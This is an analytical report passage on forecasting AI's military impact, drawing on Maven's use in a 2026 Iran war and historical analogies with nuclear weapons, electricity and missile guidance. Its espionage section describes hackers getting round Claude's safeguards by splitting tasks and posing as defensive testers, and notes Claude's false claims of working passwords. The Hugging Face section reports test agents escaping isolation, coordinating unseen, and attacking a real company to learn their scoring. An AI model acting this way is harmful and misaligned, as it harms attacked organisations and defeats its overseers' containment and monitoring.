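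Nearly all the figures come from people who use Maven or have an interest in its reputation, and CSIS relied partly on unpublished Palantir documents. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well Maven had performed in the war.

Israel has used AI in targeting for longer. Two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, combine intelligence to recommend targets, according to the Washington Institute. They too have been used against opponents much weaker than a great power.

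### Thirteen thousand targets later

Cooper said the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers nine months into the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

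Iran's missile arsenal shows a limit of faster targeting. In April the White House claimed that the arsenal had been "razed". In mid-November US intelligence agencies estimated, with low confidence, that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). Even the lower figure would be more than half the estimated prewar stock, a former Pentagon official said in World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026). Bombs had collapsed the entrances to underground stores, but Iran dug some of them out. It was also making about 50 missiles a month, roughly half the prewar rate.

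Yet by July, O'Connor writes, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Maven could process visible targets very quickly, but it couldn't make bombs reach deeper or stop Iranian crews from digging. An AI that chose targets ten times as fast would have exhausted the list sooner but left many of the same missiles underground.

The campaign also damaged Iran's economy and military, and AI may have contributed. Iran's effect on shipping has varied. O'Connor calls the Strait of Hormuz effectively blockaded, but AVDD's press roundup in *Strait of Hormuz SITREP* cites estimates that regional oil flows had nearly recovered by October, then fell about 20 percent in early November.

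The evidence therefore suggests that AI can affect the pace of a campaign, and may have affected how much Iran lost in the first weeks. It is a poor guide to the balance between great powers, because the United States could already bomb Iran heavily without AI, and China would have stronger air defences and more factories than Iran, as well as its own AI.

### What intelligence agencies have published

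ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the American agencies' agreed public view, says that AI has already influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts, and calls this a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare. Its discussion of AI gives no numbers and doesn't name the conflicts. ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies, used information available up to 14 March, two weeks after the Iran war began.

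ODNI is more cautious about other uses. It says only that AI has the potential to help design weapons, influence cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. It also says that the fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged, and notes that each side in Ukraine has devised new measures and countermeasures within weeks. An advantage that lasts only weeks could win a local battle, but it would end before most armies could retrain or buy new equipment. A forecaster who measured the time until the first AI advantage would get a much earlier date than one who measured the time until an advantage that survives the enemy's response.

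Official accounts from other countries help less with this question. The British NCSC assessment mentioned earlier covers cyber threats rather than battlefield use. The *PLA Daily* article on AGI is about future wars and isn't an intelligence assessment. Neither offers an independent measurement to compare with the American claims.

### Espionage with Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

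People chose the targets. To get round Claude's safeguards, they split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Claude then explored the targets' systems, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at four to six important decisions per campaign. If staff time limited the group, the same people could have run five to ten times as many operations as without AI.

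Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude's output sometimes included false claims to have working passwords, or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check it. Anthropic's account is hard to verify because the company published few technical details that outsiders could test. The company was also reporting on misuse of its own product, which embarrassed it but advertised what the product could do.

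### The Hugging Face break-in

AI agents carried out the other intrusion without orders from a person. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scoring them.

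Both cases are evidence of ability outside the laboratory, because the attackers had to get into the networks of real organisations. On the ranges described earlier, AISI's designers had placed the attackers inside the network. The Hugging Face attack also comes closer to the definition of an autonomous cyber operation, since nobody chose the target or approved the steps. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025, so a forecaster who counts it as the milestone would start the lag ten months earlier than one who counts only the Hugging Face attack.

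Neither intrusion shifted the balance between states. The Chinese group collected secrets, as intelligence agencies had done for decades, and Anthropic reported no disabled weapons or lasting loss of military capacity. The Hugging Face attack hit a private company, and no government was behind it. Even a much more destructive attack may not affect a war. ODNI records that on 11 March a group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company. Whether or not the claim was true, the US air campaign continued for weeks afterwards.

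The espionage case complicates forecasts based on which country has the best model. A group that Anthropic tied to the Chinese state used an American model, so China didn't have to catch up with American developers to benefit from their work. Anthropic could close the group's accounts, though, which makes another country's AI risky to depend on in a war.

### The missing comparison

To know what AI changed, a researcher would need to compare a war with AI to a similar one without it, but there has been only one Iran campaign. AI could have helped a great deal even in a long war without victory, because the campaign might have gone worse without it.

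*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) tries to compare harm to civilians in Somalia before and after US forces there received early Maven software in December 2017, more than a decade into their covert campaign. Shabibi found no evidence that the software reduced the harm, which rose after it arrived. This is one of the few attempts to measure an outcome rather than speed. But the US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have increased the harm on its own. The number of strikes that used Maven also remains classified, so nobody outside the government can separate them from the rest.

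The attack on a girls' school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, raises the same difficulty. It killed more than 150 people, by the lowest of several counts. Klare reports that intelligence records did not show that the building had been converted from military to civilian use, and that AI's role is unclear. Officials told *The New York Times* that human error was the more likely cause. Analysts can't tell whether Maven made such mistakes more or less common without knowing how often staff made them before it was introduced. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries that don't assess the effects of their AI tools can't know whether the tools are helping.

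Armed forces could get better evidence on smaller questions. A Ukrainian brigade could fit AI guidance to a randomly chosen half of its drones and compare how many of each kind destroyed their targets under the same jamming. This would measure the effect on a battle fairly well, but not the effect on a war, because Russia would respond to the drones as a whole, and its response would change the results for both halves.

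### Faster use or a better model?

Some people who work on military AI think speed of use now matters more than having the best model. Aaron Estes, a former intelligence official who is now a vice president at the security company Binary Defense, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage moves to deployment speed, operational data, links to command systems and willingness to use AI. Estes works for a vendor, but other evidence supports his view. Ukraine got its drone results from public models and combat data. Maven also seems to have gained much of its speed by connecting systems that staff had used separately. Its founding director, Drew Cukor, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

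The history of Maven also shows how long adoption can take. Its image-recognition software reached the field in December 2017, but the first campaign on the scale of Iran began more than eight years later. Claude took about 15 months, from a partnership announced in November 2024 to the opening strikes. It spread faster partly because Maven already had users, data feeds and access to classified networks. Forecasters who treat 15 months as the normal lag for a new model would leave out the years spent building Maven.

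When two states develop similar AI, the one that fields it first depends on both its lead in models and its speed of adoption:

A's lead in fielding = A's lead in models + (B's fielding time − A's fielding time)

If the United States were six months ahead of China in models but needed three years to field a system that China could field in two, China would have the system in service six months earlier. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, certifying vendors and models can by itself take the American military more than a year, while the American lead in models is only two or three months. These figures are rough, and China's secret military models could be better or worse than its public ones. But if the figures are even roughly right, when an American company reaches a milestone is a poor guide to which country's military will benefit first.

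The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic could test how much the choice of model matters. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said putting a replacement into classified systems would take a lot of work. If Maven performs equally well with another company's model, that would be good evidence that leading models are interchangeable for this job, but outsiders would know only if the Pentagon published the comparison.

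Using AI faster isn't enough to win a war either. The United States used AI faster and on a larger scale than Iran did, and still hadn't won their war after nine months. If Estes is right, no capability milestone alone predicts a military outcome well. A forecaster would also have to estimate how quickly each state can put the AI into service, what weapons and supplies the state will have by then, and how its opponent will respond.

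But "good enough" is a capability milestone, and it differs from task to task. AI became good enough to find vehicles in drone video years ago, so armies now differ in how far they have adopted it. If better AI could find quiet submarines, the first state with a model able to work out how might gain an advantage that a rival without such a model couldn't match, however fast it adopted AI. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations similarly expects that superintelligence would transform the whole strategic landscape, but cautions in *The AI Balance of Power* that its arrival isn't certain.

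## Which event mattered in earlier military technologies

Armed forces have usually taken years or decades to turn a new technology into an advantage. Those lags are of little use to a forecaster who doesn't know which event to measure them from. The best kind of event to forecast from would have been different for the atomic bomb, electricity and missile guidance.

### Nuclear weapons

Physicists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The United States tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Over the next fifteen years or so, both countries built large arsenals and several ways to deliver them.

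The first chain reaction had no direct military use, and it was a fair guide to when a bomb would follow only in states that had already committed themselves to the remaining steps. The United States and the Soviet Union both had crash programmes. The American test came 31 months after the first chain reaction, and Soviet scientists, who achieved their own in December 1946, tested a bomb 32 months later. France took more than eleven years to get from its first reactor to its first test, and Canada, which had a reactor running in 1945, never built a bomb.

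The first test best marks the start of the American monopoly, because the United States dropped two bombs on Japan within 24 days of it. A failed test in July would not have ruled out the Hiroshima bomb, though, because that bomb used a different, uranium design that nobody had tested. The monopoly also did not give the United States a decisive advantage over another great power. The country had few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite them.

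The Soviet test ended the monopoly, and American aircraft detected its fallout within days, but it did not produce a stalemate. The political scientists Lieber and Press (2016) argue in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that a disarming strike by either superpower did not become impossible until the mid-1960s. By then each side had so many weapons, on such varied delivery systems, that the inaccurate missiles of the time were bound to leave many of them intact. They write elsewhere that in the 1950s the United States still planned to win a world war by launching a massive nuclear strike as soon as the Soviets invaded Western Europe.

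| Outcome | Event that best marks it | Lag from the first American test |
|---|---|---|
| One state has a usable bomb | First American test, 1945 | Weeks |
| Its rival has one too | First Soviet test, 1949 | 4 years |
| Neither can disarm the other | Large, varied arsenals on both sides, mid-1960s | About 20 years |

The last row depends on how much retaliation it takes to deter an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school that thinks even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because an attacker can't be sure of destroying all of it. Optimists would date the stalemate to soon after 1949. American planners also disagreed about how much retaliation was needed. In 1959, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Navy argued that being able to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet population centres was enough, and that 45 Polaris missile submarines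 could come close to doing so. The proposal appealed to people who wanted to save money, but others thought it too risky.

Katzke and Futerman note that the case for racing to superintelligence requires it to resemble nuclear weapons, a single development that shifts the balance at once. The bomb only partly fit that description. The first test created a new kind of weapon overnight, but whether the United States could defeat the Soviet Union with it depended on how many bombs and bombers each side had. For superintelligence, the equivalent of the stockpile would be the number of copies a state could run and the weapons it had built with their help. A forecaster who uses the nuclear analogy should therefore consider those quantities as well as the date of the first system.

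Automated AI research is more like the chain reaction. It matters because of what it leads to, and it could happen in secret. How soon a weapon followed would depend on whether the state was already funding everything else the weapon needed.

### Electricity

Electricity changed armed forces at least as deeply as the bomb did, but it is hard to say when. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, treat it as the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has many uses across industries, and delivers its full benefits only when people redesign other things around it. Factories, for instance, gained most from electricity after replacing a central steam engine with a separate motor for each machine.

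Ding and Dafoe expect a technology like this to affect military strength in three ways. It leads to many modest improvements instead of one great weapon. It raises industrial output, so the country can make more of every weapon. And its largest effects come late, because armed forces have to train specialists and reorganise. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took another 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

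A 2021 draft by Ding and Dafoe gives dates for two electrical technologies. The lags below start from Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of radio waves in 1888 and the alternating-current motor of 1886.

| Use | First in service | Widespread | Lag from invention to widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914 | 26 years |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938 (Germany) | 50 years |
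| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s | 1914 (half the British battle fleet) | 28 years |
| Electrically powered army machine guns | 1950s | 1960s (United States) | About 80 years |

The British navy was firing guns electrically more than a decade before the motor that the third row uses as its starting point. Electricity as a whole has no obvious starting point either. The draft lists an 1871 dynamo and an 1884 steam turbine generator among the founding inventions, whereas the published article lists an 1866 dynamo and the 1886 transformer. Any average lag from "the invention of electricity" would depend heavily on which invention is counted as the start.

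People mostly watched for the wrong event. Many expected a war-winning electrical weapon, and a magazine in 1911 predicted that by 1950 guns would be as obsolete as the bow and arrow. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use. In the 1930s the British Air Ministry, worried by rumours of a German death ray, asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into one. He thought it unlikely and said he was working on the more promising problem of radio detection. Radar went on to play a central part in the Second World War, before the death ray that a forecaster might have conditioned on had appeared.

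The level of adoption would have been a better guide to the military balance than any invention. Electric motors supplied under 5 percent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. In the Second World War, American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

Adoption also set apart rivals with similar access to the basic inventions. Russia pioneered radio jamming in war in 1904. But in 1914, when the Germans captured 100,000 Russian soldiers at the Battle of Tannenberg, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders. Russia did not match Britain's 1910 output of electricity per person until 1930.

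Russia was poorer than Britain, which might explain the gap without any special role for electricity. To check, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, a narrower technology from the same period. Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships, and Russia's *Bars* class sank eight. All the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913, only 13 years after the US Navy introduced the first modern submarine. This supports the idea that narrow devices spread differently from general-purpose technologies, though it is one comparison between two countries.

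Ding and Dafoe apply the timetable of electrification to AI. American factories made large productivity gains about four decades after the dynamo and light bulb. A similar delay after the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s would put AI's main military effects around the 2050s.

Those forty years start with deep learning, not with AGI. Roughly 20 years would remain if AGI arrived in 2032, and hardly any if it arrived in 2050. Counting the forty years from AGI in 2032 would instead give an end date of 2072. On this theory, AGI would be one improvement among many in a process already under way, and knowing its date would help little in predicting when that process ends.

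The 2050s are a rough estimate even if the theory is right. That date assumes the four-decade delay seen in factories. Ding and Dafoe consider military electrification complete only in the Second World War, about six decades after the light bulb, and the same delay from the early 2010s would end in the 2070s. But some military effects came much sooner, as at Tannenberg in 1914. The draft also cites evidence that the wait for productivity gains has shortened with each new general-purpose technology.

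AGI might break the pattern altogether, because it could do much of the work needed to adopt it. With electricity, people had to train the electricians and redesign the factories. Senior officers would still have to accept AGI, though.

### Accuracy and sensors

The nuclear stalemate of the 1960s depended partly on inaccurate missiles. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argue that better guidance and sensors have since made nuclear forces much easier to destroy. Many improvements contributed to this, rather than a single invention. Missiles became more accurate year by year, submarines got better at fixing their position before firing, and satellites, drones and data processing all improved.

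They calculated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, which summarises the article. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, these figures can be used to estimate the outcome of an attack on 200 silos.

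| Warheads per silo | Silos expected to survive, 1985 | Silos expected to survive, 2017 | Chance that none survive, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 20 | Almost zero |
| 2 | 166 | 2 | 13 percent |
| 3 | 151 | 0.2 | 82 percent |

At the 1985 odds, an attacker would have needed 49 warheads to be 99 percent sure of destroying one silo, but in 2017 two were enough. Using several warheads was also less practical in 1985, because one that missed could explode nearby and wreck the next. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that Lieber and Press think accurate warheads remove this problem.

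The table also shows why a tenfold improvement in one capability may not be enough. With one warhead per silo, the attacker in 2017 would still face about 20 surviving missiles. A second warhead per silo raises the chance of destroying every missile from almost nothing to 13 percent, and a third raises it to 82 percent. If the defender doubled its silos to 400, the chance with two warheads per silo would fall to 2 percent. China has been enlarging its arsenal on about this scale. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press expected it to grow from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years.

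The evidence about submarines and mobile launchers is weaker. In a reply, Snyder and Pelopidas (*New Era or New Error?*, 2019) object that Lieber and Press offer no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines have become more vulnerable. Ludvik points out that Lieber and Press's submarine evidence comes from the Cold War, because the current capabilities of submarines and the forces that hunt them are secret. He also notes that Lieber and Press mapped how well sensors could monitor North Korea's roads for mobile missiles, but admitted in a footnote that the results don't carry over to countries as large as Russia or China.

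These objections weaken any claim that a great power has lost its second-strike capability, though they don't refute the silo calculation. Lieber and Press themselves think the strongest states can still protect their forces, but that smaller nuclear powers will struggle to. Even a vulnerable arsenal doesn't necessarily lead to an attack. Ludvik found that no past crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power able to disarm it ended in a disarming strike.

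A forecaster in 1985 would have needed to track warhead accuracy, sensor quality, and the number and type of targets, and to ask when all three would together permit a disarming strike. There was no single date to wait for, and an advantage in any of the three could disappear. At times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, but the Soviet Union later built quieter ones.

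### Three patterns and their AI counterparts

| Pattern | Historical case | What a forecaster should have conditioned on | Closest AI milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device | The atomic bomb | The first test for a monopoly, and survivable arsenals for a stalemate | Superintelligence, if one state reaches it suddenly |
| A general-purpose technology | Electricity | The level of adoption in each rival's industry and armed forces | None; AGI would be one step in a longer process |
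| Accumulating capabilities | Guidance and sensing | Several thresholds crossed together, relative to the rival's defences | Narrow abilities, such as tracking submarines or autonomous cyber operations |

The patterns can overlap. Ding and Dafoe trace precision warfare to the spread of the transistor, so accurate missiles are both a late product of a general-purpose technology and an example of accumulating capabilities. AI could similarly spread slowly through armies, and one application, such as submarine detection, could upset nuclear deterrence decades before that spread was complete.

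Three cases can't show which pattern is most likely, because there is only one of each and all three are famous because they turned out to matter. A longer list doesn't necessarily help, because scholars choose what goes on it. Ding and Dafoe's draft mentions a review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, that leaves out electricity. Someone who took base rates from that review would conclude that military change nearly always comes from identifiable weapons and methods. Pruet and colleagues, by contrast, think general-purpose advances and long-run economic shifts have often mattered more than particular weapons. One of their examples, the marine chronometer, fits none of the patterns neatly. It was a single device that inventors built for merchant shipping, but it exposed distant countries to European navies by letting sailors work out their longitude.

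A fairer sample would start from old predictions instead of famous technologies. Researchers could search military journals from 1890, 1920 and 1950 for every invention expected to transform war, then record which ones did, how long they took, and which earlier event would have given the best warning. The sample would then include failures such as the death ray as well as successes such as radar.
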